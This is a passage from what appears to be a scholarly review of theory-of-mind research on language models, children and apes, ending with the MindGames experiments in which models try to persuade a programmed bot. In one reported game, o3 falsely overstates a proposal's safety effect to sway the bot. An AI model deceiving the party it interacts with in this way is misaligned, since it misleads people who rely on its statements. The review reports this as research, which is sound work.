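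In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, the published version of his study, Kosinski (2024) used 40 tasks with this control built in. Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories and reversed versions of all four. The reversed stories catch another shortcut, which is answering based on where an object is usually kept. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. If the fork starts in the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer.

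A model had to get all eight stories right to pass a task. If each story has two possible answers, guessing succeeds once in 256 tries. The GPT-3.5 version reported at 93% in 2023 passed only 20% of these tasks. Stricter marking probably explains only part of the fall. A model with a 93% chance of getting each story right, and independent errors, would pass about 56% of the tasks (0.93⁸), and more if its errors clustered in the same tasks. The rest of the fall could come from the true-belief stories or from other changes in the material. GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-old children. This score is much better evidence than the original 93%, because a model could not have reached it just by expecting mistakes or expecting forks to be in kitchens.

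Another control is to change something that should make no difference, such as a name or the phrasing, to catch a model that depends on exact wording. Ullman found an example by accident. He tested GPT-3.5 on what Sam believes is in the transparent bag, and had it complete a sentence saying that she is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating something. The model gave 95% to "chocolate" for her belief, but favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36% for what she loves eating. An earlier version of his paper had reported "chocolate" for both. He traced the difference to an extra space before a sentence in his original text.

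Small changes that should alter the answer, like the clear plastic, expose a model that recognises the type of story and gives its usual ending. They work best together with the irrelevant changes, because only a model that responds to the right details does well on both. A model that never adjusts its answer passes every test with an irrelevant change, and one that switches at the slightest edit may pass many of the tests with a relevant change.

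*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included the published tasks on which it had matched or beaten people. Testing a model on newly written stories can reveal whether it relied on memorized wording. It can't rule out a memorized plot, because a new story in which someone secretly moves a marble-like object while another character is away still has the old plot. New stories also lose their value once a model has trained on them. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a company updates a model on the items it failed. The model then fails less often, but only as a stored multiplication table would if someone added a line after each wrong answer. They therefore recommend testing openly available models, which nobody can quietly update. Ullman declined to provide a program that generates altered stories, because a model could train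 on its output.

The remaining control is a version without mental content, like Zaitchik's photograph of an object that somebody then moves. A model that handles the belief story but not the photograph may have learned little beyond the Sally-Anne plot. If it fails both, it may be having trouble following the events. For the transparent bag, an experimenter could ask what a camera pointed at the bag would record. A model that answered "chocolate" would be failing to account for the transparent plastic, even without having to reason about Sam's beliefs. Passing both versions is less informative, since a model could do so with a general rule that records go out of date.

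### Whether newer models still fail

Most of the models in the original dispute are now obsolete. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-3-mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off. Every model scored perfectly on ordinary Sally-Anne stories, except Grok-3-mini, which made mistakes on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

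Newer models might have been trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new tasks for seven of his changes, one for each. They gave half marks for nearly correct reasoning or for a correction made afterwards. Each figure below averages two scores.

| Change to the story | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
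| Label the character cannot use | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Friend tells the character the truth | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Character wrote the false label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Object moved while on, not in, the containers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

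The reasoning models mostly solved stories with five of the seven changes and mostly failed those with the other two. In one failed story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. The flower should be in plain view when Adu returns. Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. This doesn't fully explain why transparency caused so little trouble when there was a label. In the original bag story, Ullman states that people can see what is inside, but in the cat story he only mentions a glass chest and leaves the reader to infer the rest. If the new stories followed that pattern, the models may have handled transparency correctly only when the text spelled out its effect.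 The question may also have caused some of the errors. Adu still believes that the flower is on the chest as he opens the door, so he might glance there first. Ullman had tried to rule out this possibility by adding that John looks carefully around the room, and GPT-3.5 still got it wrong. Each change was tested with only one new story, so the zeros justify more tests but don't measure how often these models fail.

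On the five easier changes, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to Claude finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind. In one example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box holds shoes, but it switched to toys when the experimenters asked why. They take this as a sign that Claude could solve the problem all along. But asking why may have implied that the answer was wrong. Asking the same question after correct answers would show whether Claude also abandons those.

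Moore and colleagues cite two papers from 2026, along with Ullman's, as evidence that models answer slightly modified stories inconsistently. These are *Beyond Sally-Anne*, by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, and a paper by Nina Van Rooy on GPT-4, which is too old to tell us much about current models. The list of failures from 2023 is mostly out of date. Reasoning models from 2025 still failed on some altered stories, but those results don't show how later models would do.

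### Human answers or human computation

Hu and colleagues think that testing more models on more tasks will not end the dispute, because the two sides mean different things by theory of mind. Most positive studies test whether a model gives the same answers as people, while most negative studies use altered stories as evidence that it reaches its answers by a different procedure. Both sides could be right about GPT-3.5, since it could match people's answers to the opaque-bag story without using the same procedure.

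They prefer tests of the procedure, since nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. One example is the AGENT benchmark, where a model may learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on a scene with a hole in a barrier. The principle that people avoid needless effort still applies, although the scene looks different. Another example is BigToM, which uses a language model to write stories from a causal diagram of what a character perceives, wants, believes and does, so that testers can change one part without changing the rest.

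This standard is difficult to apply because psychologists do not agree on what procedure people use. Hu and colleagues mention three candidates: working backwards through a theory of how mental states cause actions, simulating the other person with one's own decision-making, and mapping visible cues directly to mental states. If people sometimes use the third, a model could compute as people do without having a causal model. A model might also use a procedure that people don't, yet correctly work out how Sam's belief would change under actions that nobody has yet tried. That ability matters more for planning than resemblance to people in either sense.

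### What a perfect score would leave open

Ullman expected later models to pass his alterations, and thought they might do so by gradually covering the space of possible stories. Sam's story, for example, can vary in whether she can see into the bag, whether she can read, whether a friend has told her the truth, and whether she filled the bag herself, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The original story and the four versions that change one fact cover five of these, so a model could pass by memorizing five answers. The other eleven require some idea of how the facts interact. For instance, if the bag is clear, it doesn't matter whether Sam can read. Testing all sixteen would make memorization a less plausible explanation, but a large enough network could still have learned every combination from text.

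Researchers can inspect a language model's internal numbers as well as its answers. Jamali and colleagues (2023), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that these numbers carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. This finding is observational, so the information could be present without affecting the model's answer. A stronger experiment would overwrite the numbers that seem to stand for John's belief, so that they indicate the box instead of the basket. If they work as a belief, the model should now predict that John will search the box, but its answer about where the cat really is should stay the same. Hu and colleagues warn that even then, deciding which numbers count as a belief depends on a prior definition of theory of mind.

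Correct answers to a family of altered stories are still better evidence of causal understanding than a correct answer to one. The experimenter changes one fact and holds the others fixed, so the answers show whether the model's predictions change with that fact as Sam's belief would. A planner needs this kind of knowledge, but it also has to decide which fact to change, a choice the experimenter always makes in the altered stories. For example, if Sam cannot read, correcting the label will not make her expect popcorn, but telling her what is inside or opening the bag will.

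## Studies of children, apes and adults who must act on another's beliefs

In an altered story, the experimenter decides what to change and the subject only answers. Psychologists who study children and apes have gone further by putting the subject in a room with someone who holds a false belief and watching what the subject does.

In *A nonverbal false belief task*, Call and Tomasello (1999) used a test that needed no language, so that apes could take it. One adult hides a reward in one of two identical containers. Another adult, the communicator, watches and then helps the subject by putting a marker on the container she believes holds the reward. On the critical trials, the first adult switches the containers while the communicator isn't looking, so she marks the wrong one. A subject who understands her mistake will ignore the marker and take the other container. The subjects were seven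 apes (chimpanzees and orangutans) and 28 children aged four and five. Five-year-olds passed readily and the apes failed. But a child could also pass by following the rule "ignore the marker if she missed the switch", without considering what the communicator believes.

### Helping a man who opens the wrong box

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) relied on children's readiness to help adults, which appears soon after their first birthday. In the false-belief version, a man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes and leaves the room. An assistant moves it to the other box and locks both with pins, which the child has learned to remove. The man comes back, tugs at the first box, can't open it and sits down looking puzzled. If he thinks the caterpillar is still there, he presumably wants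 it, so the child should get it from the other box. In the true-belief version, he watches the assistant move the toy, so he must want the first box open for some other reason, and the child should open it for him.

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) adapted the test for 34 apes at Leipzig Zoo: 23 chimpanzees, six orangutans and five bonobos. Each ape had six trials and got a grape whichever box it unlocked, so choosing correctly brought no extra reward. The table gives the share of trials in which the apes chose the box that now held the toy.

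| Subjects | Man did not see the move | Man saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| 2½-year-olds (24) | 83% | 25% |
| 18-month-olds (50) | 72% | 16% |
| 16-month-olds (50) | 80% | 44% |
| Great apes (34) | 77% | 53% |

A subject who works out the man's goal from his belief should score high in the first column and low in the second. The two older groups of children did. The 16-month-olds and the apes also behaved differently in the two conditions, but they chose at chance when the man had seen the move. Apes may find it hard to imagine someone wanting to open an empty box, and 16-month-olds may find it hard to leave a toy alone.

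The infant percentages omit 44 infants who didn't help and 32 who helped only with a parent's assistance, although including those 32 gave similar results. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported in 2018 that they failed to replicate the infant finding.

Some psychologists accept that infants register other people's false beliefs but deny that infants can use them. *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* attributes this view to Josef Perner, who holds that such a representation can produce an expectation but cannot guide how the infant acts towards another person. The finding that infants fetch the toy for a mistaken man seriously challenges this view.

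They might still be responding to his ignorance rather than to a false belief. Fabricius, Gonzales and Pesch (2021), in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, argue that young children pass false-belief tasks because they understand that seeing leads to knowing in the moment. On their account, these children don't yet understand that knowledge can persist as a memory or belief after the situation changes.

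In a second study, Buttelmann and colleagues tested whether 29 of the apes were simply fetching the toy for anyone who didn't know where it was. In one condition, the man saw the assistant put the toy in a box before he left. In the other, he left while she was still holding it, so he came back with no particular belief about where it was. The apes chose the box with the toy on 72% of trials in the first condition and 50% in the second. If they had been fetching it for anyone who didn't know where it was, both figures should have been high.

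This control does not rule out the last-place-seen rule. The researchers themselves raise the rule as an objection to an earlier study, in which apes looked towards the place where a man would search. Here the rule can be applied in reverse: if someone tugs at the place where he last saw a thing, he wants that thing. This implies that the man wants the toy if he is mistaken about where it is, and the empty box if he saw the toy moved. The rule gives no answer if he last saw the toy in somebody's hand.

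Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014), in *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, tried to avoid the rule by giving the experimenter a false belief about a box she had never seen opened. She and the infant found a block in each of three boxes with pictures of blocks on them. A fourth box, with the same pictures, held a spoon. The experimenter either saw the spoon too or was out of the room when the infant saw it. Later she came in carrying an empty bowl, reached for the fourth box and said that she needed "it". The infant could then give her either a block or a spoon. Of the 18 infants in each condition, 12 gave her the spoon if she had seen it in the box, and 12 gave her the block if she hadn't.

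The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The experimenters had excluded another 21 infants, and p rose to 0.092 when they included the 11 who had taken an object for themselves or given it to a parent.

Buttelmann and colleagues argue that an infant who relied on rules would need one rule that people expect a box to hold what is pictured on it, another that they expect it to hold what they have already seen inside it, and a third for the moved toy. Attributing beliefs covers all three cases, but so does one looser rule, that people who reach for a kind of box want whatever they last saw in one. An infant who followed this rule would be tracking what someone has seen and extending that to a box the person has never looked into, which is already much of what attributing a belief involves.

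### Competing for hidden food

Most of the experiments that chimpanzees failed required them to cooperate with a human. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, had chimpanzees compete with one another instead. Two chimpanzees sit on opposite sides of a table with three buckets on it. The subject sees the experimenter put food in two of the buckets, while its rival sees only one being filled. They then take turns choosing, and neither sees the other's first choice.

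A chimpanzee that chooses second should go for the food its rival doesn't know about, because the rival has probably taken the other piece, but one that chooses first has no such reason. Comparing the two tests what the researchers call the evil eye hypothesis, that a chimpanzee avoids any food it has seen a rival look at. If this hypothesis were right, the chimpanzee would avoid the same bucket whether it chose first or second.

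The ten chimpanzees chose the unseen food slightly more often when they went second. Calculated from their individual scores, and excluding choices of buckets without food, the rate was about 59% when they went second and 50% when they went first. For twelve six-year-old children competing for toys, the same calculation gives 76% and 40%.

When human adults chose first, they tended to take the reward that the rival knew about and leave the one the rival didn't know about for their next turn. The children picked up this strategy during the experiment, perhaps because it worked, but the chimpanzees never did. It comes closer to planning than anything else in these competitive games, though the player only uses a gap in the rival's knowledge and doesn't change what the rival knows.

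Kaminski and colleagues then tested false belief with eight chimpanzees, 20 three-year-olds and 20 six-year-olds. The subject and a rival both watched a good reward go into one of three cups. The experimenter then lifted it out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes behind a screen that blocked the rival's view. The rival always chose first, and the subject could then go for the good reward or take a poorer one that was always available. A rival who didn't see the reward put back in the same cup still had a true belief and would probably take it, but one who didn't see it moved to another cup would look in the wrong place and leave it behind.

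Six-year-olds went for the good reward more often when the rival had not seen it moved than when he had not seen it put back in the same place. Chimpanzees went for it more often whenever the rival had missed this last step, but it made no difference whether the reward had been moved or put back. They took account of what the rival had seen but did not work out where he would look as a result. The three-year-olds mostly settled for the poorer reward, so their choices provide little evidence about either ability.

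Great apes have since passed several false-belief tests, as Kano et al. (2019) note. The stakes may partly explain why they failed earlier ones. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes did better at helping because their own food didn't depend on their choice and so distracted them less.

### Taking part without explaining, and explaining without taking part

Moore and colleagues accept that these tasks are interactive but argue that they don't test causal understanding of mental states. The subject has to act differently depending on what another person has seen, but a learned link between what the person saw and how to act would be enough. Because the experimenter has already fixed what the other person believes, the subject never has to work out what that person would do with a different belief, or how to give them one.

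In the caterpillar experiment, seven of the twelve 2½-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell the man where the toy was, compared with one of the twelve in the true-belief condition, where he had seen it move. Ten infants did the same in the false-belief condition, mostly by pointing, compared with four in the true-belief condition. Buttelmann and colleagues also describe a girl who told the man about the new place as he walked in. When he still tugged at the first box, she opened it for him, apparently assuming that he now knew where the toy was and wanted something else. They left her out of the results because she had in effect moved herself from the false-belief condition to the true-belief one. She had changed his belief and then acted on the consequences, which is closer to planning theory of mind than the choice of box that the experiment was designed to measure. She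 is only one child, but the others tried to tell the man more often when he was mistaken, which suggests that they weren't just announcing where the toy was.

Happé's strange stories ask children to explain why a character says something. In one, soldiers ask a prisoner where his army's tanks are. He knows that they will expect him to lie, so he tells the truth. A child who answers "because that's where they are" hasn't explained his motive. A good answer is that he wanted the soldiers to look elsewhere and expected them not to believe him, which explains how his words would affect their beliefs and therefore their actions. The short stories task, which Dodell-Feder and colleagues published in 2013, asks adults to explain subtler behaviour.

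But the prisoner has already made the plan, and recognising why it should work is easier than inventing it. A child who couldn't say how a bluff works may also earn credit for a stock phrase such as "he was bluffing". The child never has to find out what the soldiers expect, because that is stated in the story.

### Choosing an argument for a parent

Moore and colleagues think persuasion tasks for children come closest to combining interaction with causal understanding. They cite Bartsch and London (2000), Bartsch and colleagues (2011) and Peterson and colleagues (2018). In the simplest of these tasks, the child hears what a listener believes or likes and picks the argument that fits that belief or preference.

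In a typical item, a boy wants a pet bird, but his mother objects that birds are noisy. Children are asked whether he should promise her a quiet bird or a clean one. The quiet bird is the right choice because she is worried about noise, not cleanliness. Four- and five-year-olds find such items harder when the mother believes two things, for example that the bird would be clean and noisy, because they then have to work out which belief makes her object.

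A right answer is good evidence only if the child reached it by thinking about the mother. With two options, a guess is right half the time, and a child might also pick "quiet" because it is the opposite of "noisy". A better item would set the mother's belief against the facts. Suppose the child knows that the bird is quiet but messy, while the mother thinks it is tidy but noisy. A child who thinks only about the bird will offer to clean the cage, while one who thinks about the mother will tell her the bird is quiet. Even this item wouldn't require the child to come up with the argument or find out what the mother's objection is. Moore and colleagues add that tasks with so few choices are too simple to reveal meaningful differences between adults.

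Asking children to make up their own arguments removes part of this problem. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* reports two studies in which 253 children aged four to eight created or selected arguments to persuade a parent in a picture story. Older children used more arguments that addressed the parent's belief, and children who understood false beliefs were more likely to use such arguments. The parent was still a character in a story, so the child never saw whether the argument worked.

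In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson and colleagues had 167 children aged three to twelve hold unscripted persuasive conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic, and theory of mind often develops late in both groups. Sophisticated arguments that gave the listener a lot of information became more common with age in every group. This design avoids a forced choice, but the experimenter loses much of the control over what the child knows about the listener.

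The usual way of scoring persuasion in free conversation also makes its link with theory of mind hard to interpret. According to *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, researchers have mainly scored the variety and quality of a child's arguments, and have taken both as signs that the child can adopt the listener's perspective. A correlation between persuasion and theory of mind is then partly a correlation between two measures of theory of mind. A child who changes her mother's mind with one blunt remark could also score lower than a child who makes five thoughtful remarks without persuading anyone.

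### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues call teaching one of the most extensively studied forms of planning with theory of mind in adults. They describe a game in which players move across a board with penalties on squares of certain colours. Players either just do the task or show a learner something about it, such as which colour to avoid.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Purple squares cost points and orange squares are safe. Two equally short routes avoid the purple squares, one crossing an orange square and the other using only white ones. A player who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer either, so suppose she takes each half the time. A learner who knows the white squares are safe is watching, and he thinks orange is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If she crosses the orange square, he learns that it is safe, because she would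 never step on a dangerous one. If she takes the white route, he moves away from the truth:

P(orange safe | white route) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A player who wants to show a learner which colours are safe should therefore always cross the orange square when it is safe. To work this out, she has to value a route by its effect on his belief as well as by the points it earns. Ho and colleagues likewise describe showing as planning in a task that combines the original task with a model of the learner's mind. The model can also include the learner's view of the teacher. If he knows that she is showing and not just doing, he can infer from her taking the white route that orange is dangerous, since otherwise she would have crossed it.

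Here the player intervenes on the learner's belief without speaking. A practised teacher might do the same from habit, having found that big, obvious detours work. Changing what the learner already knows would help to distinguish planning from habit. If the learner has just found out that orange is safe, a player who is planning no longer has a reason to cross it, while one acting from habit may still do so.

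People also plan some of what they say around how a listener will take it. If Harold asks Grace whether she likes Lebanese food and she doesn't, "excellent" would mislead him and "terrible" might hurt him, so she says "not bad". Researchers have modelled such choices with the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by working out what a listener will infer from them. A related model captures how people balance wanting to learn something against wanting to look competent. Even preschool children change how they present themselves according to what their audience knows. Adults are worse at managing the impression they make when they have to keep something else in mind, as we would expect if this takes planning. But Ho and colleagues point out that people say "how are you?" without planning.

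The same review called for tasks that compare how people and models plan to change someone's emotions. Chen and colleagues provided one in 2024 with their *GoldenBalls* experiments, in which the planning model's choices closely matched people's. The showing game tests whether people choose an action for the belief it will produce, which the *GoldenBalls* experiments do not test.

### Evidence from the brain

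If prediction and planning rely on one causal model, they might also share brain regions, and Ho and colleagues review evidence that they do. The temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain above the ears, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, are very active when people follow stories, films or cartoons that require them to understand the characters' minds. Activity is particularly high when people need a character's beliefs or desires to predict something unusual.

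Both regions are also active when people choose their own actions based on what someone else thinks or wants. In the experiments the review cites, people picked words for a partner in a cooperative game, described a character the listener only partly knew, took an object from a shared pot, or made up misleading clues for an opponent. Deception is the most studied case. When people deceive spontaneously for a reward, they also use the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps them make effortful choices between possible responses. This fits the idea that planning takes more work than prediction.

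Overlapping brain activity during prediction and planning is weak evidence that both use the same model, because planning includes prediction. Someone inventing a misleading clue has to predict how the opponent will interpret it, so the overlap would appear even if a separate system did the rest of the planning. The regions are also large enough to hold more than one process. Disrupting a region is a stronger test than measuring its activity. Magnetic stimulation that interferes with the right temporo-parietal junction makes people rely less on mental states when they morally judge other people's actions, but that experiment did not test whether the same stimulation would make anyone worse at changing someone's mind.

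Ho and colleagues say that few experiments have compared prediction and intervention directly. A fair comparison would use the same characters with the same beliefs, and ask people on some trials to predict where a character will go and on others to choose what to tell him. Both kinds of trial would have to be equally difficult, because otherwise extra activity during planning might show only that planning is harder. The planning trials would also need to offer more than a handful of possible remarks.

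## Persuading a programmed target in the MindGames experiments

In the pet-bird story, a child hears what the mother objects to and then picks one of two arguments. In 2025, Moore and colleagues gave adults and language models a harder persuasion task called MindGames. The persuader has to find out what the other player wants, write the messages and decide how much to reveal. The other player is a program, so the experimenters know exactly what would change its choice.

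### The game

The two players, a persuader and a target, discuss a policy. The five cover stories are about language models, settling the Moon, energy from the ocean, education, and whether a school should stop serving meat. Each story has three proposals and three attributes, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. Each proposal can raise an attribute, lower it or leave it unchanged, which makes nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and has eight messages, of up to 300 characters each, to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target starts out knowing only five.

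The target is a bot that Moore and colleagues call naively rational. In each game they give it a value for every attribute: +1 if it "likes" the attribute, −1 if it "dislikes" it and 0 if it is indifferent. The bot scores each proposal *p* by adding up the effects it knows about:

V(p) = Σ v(a) × u(p, a)

Here v(a) is the bot's value for attribute *a*, and u(p, a) is +1 if proposal *p* raises that attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it has no effect. Effects the bot doesn't know about add nothing to the score. The bot picks the proposal with the highest score and breaks ties in favor of the one it preferred earlier. It is naive because it accepts every fact it receives and makes no guesses about what the persuader is holding back. The rules don't let persuaders give it false facts.

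The language model GPT-4o sorts each incoming message. If the message discloses an effect, the bot repeats it. If the message contains an appeal (a question about what the bot knows, what it likes, or which proposal it prefers), the bot answers truthfully. The bot answers any other message with a stock reply saying that it is a perfectly rational agent and will answer questions about what it knows or likes. This reply clearly hints that the persuader should ask questions, but a persuader who only discloses effects will never see it.

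In the revealed condition, a panel on the persuader's screen lists the bot's values and the effects the bot knows about, so the persuader can win with a single message. The hidden condition does not include this panel.

A small invented game shows why the persuader has to choose facts carefully. The persuader wants the bot to choose A. The bot likes x and y and is indifferent to z. It knows that C raises x. It doesn't know that A raises x, that C lowers y, or that B raises both x and y. It does know that the other four effects are zero.

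| What the persuader tells the bot | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises x | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| C lowers y | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (tie) |
| A raises x, C lowers y | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four hidden effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A with one good fact only brings it level with C, and the tie-breaking rule keeps the bot with C. The persuader therefore has to give the bot both facts and say nothing about B.

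### What the design rules out

Moore and colleagues generated their games with a program that lists every combination of effects, values and hidden facts that meets set conditions. The bot must start out preferring one proposal, switch to a second if it learns everything, and choose the persuader's proposal if it learns just two particular facts. The game needs three proposals because with only two, a persuader could win by telling the bot everything. In these games that strategy always fails, as does talking only about the wanted proposal. Two attributes would have allowed only 56 games, while three allow tens of thousands. Moore and colleagues generated 10,000 and drew 100 at random.

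The bot's values change from game to game, so a persuader can't rely on an argument that works with most people. Praising a proposal for its safety will backfire if the bot is programmed to dislike safety. In experiments where language models change people's minds in free conversation, a model may succeed by adapting to the listener or by repeating arguments from its training text. In MindGames, eloquence doesn't help, because only the nine effects can change the bot's scores.

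The revealed condition separates finding out about the bot from using the information. The persuader has to use the effects and values in the same way in both conditions, but in the revealed condition it can already see the bot's states. If a persuader wins in the revealed condition and loses when the states are hidden, it probably has trouble finding them out. Moore and colleagues also counted each persuader's appeals to see whether winners had asked about the bot or had been lucky.

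### What random telling would achieve

The bot chooses among three proposals, but a persuader without a sensible strategy wins much less than a third of the time, because the bot starts on the wrong proposal and can easily learn too much. Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by stating effects at random, with repeats allowed.

They treated two of the nine effects as necessary for the bot to hear, two as preventing persuasion if it hears them, and five as harmless. Each random statement has a 7/9 probability of avoiding the two that prevent persuasion, so the chance of avoiding them in all *n* statements is (7/9)ⁿ.

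Given that the persuader has avoided them, each statement is equally likely to be any of the other seven effects. The chance that a particular one of the two needed effects never comes up is (6/7)ⁿ. Subtracting this from 1 once for each needed effect subtracts the cases in which both are missing twice, so (5/7)ⁿ has to go back in. The chance of winning is therefore:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

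With two statements this comes to 2.5%, and with four to 6.6%. It peaks at six:

P(win) = 0.221 × (1 − 0.793 + 0.133) = 0.075

After that, the growing risk of a fatal disclosure outweighs the benefit of saying more, and the chance is back below 5% at ten statements. Moore and colleagues set a stricter baseline of 10% for their statistical tests.

The formula simplifies the games slightly. In the invented game, a persuader who has already moved the bot to A can reveal that B raises x and still succeed, because A and B then tie and the bot stays with A. But a few cases like this would not raise the chance rate close to a third.

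### How people and models scored

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people online. These participants played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones, and earned an extra dollar for each win. Each model played 200 games in each condition. The 2025 experiment included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, along with GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Moore and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, and compared it with the same people.

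| Persuader | States hidden | States revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 18–20% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | similar to o1-preview | about 70% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | similar to o1-preview | 20% or less |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The hidden score for o1-preview is a range because the 2025 paper is inconsistent. Moore and colleagues write that people scored 11% higher than o1-preview, which makes its hidden score 18%, and elsewhere they give its ordinary hidden score as 20%. But they also write that it gained 68% in the revealed condition, which would make its hidden score 10% if they mean percentage points. Two of these three figures are close to 20%.

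o1-preview's score of 18% in the hidden condition is 36 wins in 200 games. A persuader with a true success rate of 10% would average 20 wins and would reach 36 in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 200 games. But Moore and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between the cover stories, and it did not put o1-preview significantly above 10% (p = 0.133). Even so, o1-preview's failure in this condition is much less certain than o3's.

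o3 won about 12 of its 200 hidden games. An earlier abstract by Moore and colleagues described this as below chance, but the revised paper says only that o3 did no better than chance. The revised wording is safer, since 6% is not significantly below the 10% baseline (p = 0.078) and is very close to the 7.5% that a random persuader could reach.

People's average hides large differences between them. Some never persuaded the bot in up to five games, while others persuaded it every time.

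### Telling first and asking later

The order of the messages explains much of the difference in the hidden condition. In their first message, people disclosed about 0.5 effects on average, while o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 and asked less. None of the people had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well after one message as after eight.

In one hidden game that o1-preview won, it argued for proposal A until the bot switched to A after the fifth message. It didn't ask which attributes mattered most to the bot until its seventh message. The bot replied that it disliked all three, including the development speed that o1-preview had been praising A for.

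In one game, o3 lost because it revealed effects of the proposals before asking about the bot's preferences. Its first message said that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and raise public trust, and that B would slow development. The bot disliked both speed and trust. Given the remaining effects, A could now score at most −1 and B at least 0, so o3 could no longer win. It did not ask what the bot thought of speed and trust until its fourth message. By the end it was falsely claiming that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, which did not sway the bot.

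In each hidden game, people made an average of 6.1 appeals and 2.5 disclosures, while o3 made 4.7 appeals and 5.3 disclosures. By the chance formula, a player making 5.3 random disclosures would win about 7.5% of the time, and one making 2.5 would win about 4%. o3 won 6% of the time, roughly the chance rate for its number of disclosures. People won 29% of the time, about seven times the chance rate for theirs.

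If the averages count only different effects, a formula without repeats fits better. A random set of *k* different effects wins with probability C(5, k − 2) / C(9, k), where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. This probability never exceeds 7.9%. Under either formula, random telling stays well below 29%, however many effects are told.

o3 probably wasn't choosing facts at random, however. In the lost game it chose facts that would appeal to most people, and the bot happened to have unusual tastes. A persuader who assumes that everybody wants progress and public trust will do well with some bots and badly with others, and can end up with the same score as one who picks facts blindly.

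GPT-4o's sorting of the messages adds some noise. Moore and colleagues had a person check 74 messages from the 2026 paper's experiments. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed an effect and 3 of the 17 that contained an appeal, and it wrongly found an appeal in one message. The bot can't take account of a fact that GPT-4o misses, so a persuader may send the right messages and still lose. These errors probably affected all persuaders, and they can't easily explain why o3 won 65% of the revealed games, which went through the same sorting.

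### Four changes to the hidden game

Moore and colleagues also tested the 2025 models on four variants of the hidden condition. The first removed mental language and made the persuader a scientist who needed an automated screening system to approve an experiment, with levels of rare metals as the attributes. The second added a hint that the persuader might ask what the other player liked and knew. The third gave the model a complete example game, in which a scripted persuader asked about everything and then disclosed only the two necessary facts. The example used the same cover story as the real game but different values and effects. The fourth replaced free conversation with a fixed menu of moves: ask about values, ask about knowledge, ask for the current preference, or disclose an effect.

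With the example game, o1-preview won 60% of the time. With the menu it won 80%, about the same as in the ordinary revealed condition. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. The hint did not help, although it made o1-preview ask more often. The models without extended reasoning also asked more often, and in some versions they asked in every game, but they won no more often than before.

With only 20 games per version, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78% for a score of 60%, and about 58% to 92% for a score of 80%. Both scores are well above 20%, so the improvements are probably real, but there are too few games to tell whether the menu helps more than the example.

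The menu also reminded the model that it could ask questions, spelled out exactly what each kind of question would get, and let the model choose its moves directly. GPT-4o therefore no longer had to interpret the model's messages, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Causal and associative theory of mind

Moore and colleagues think people used causal theory of mind in the hidden condition and that o3 has only the associative kind. On their account, people notice that they don't know what the bot wants or believes, ask about it, and then disclose the few facts that will change its choice, whereas o3 can match a list of likes to a list of effects but doesn't treat the bot's mental states as something it needs to find out.

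They point to the gap between o3's two scores and to its tendency to disclose more when it couldn't see the bot's states. It disclosed 4.0 effects per game when the states were visible and 5.3 when they were hidden. People disclosed about the same number in both conditions (2.4 and 2.5), but nearly doubled their appeals when the states were hidden, from 3.4 to 6.1. o3's appeals rose less, from 3.3 to 4.7.

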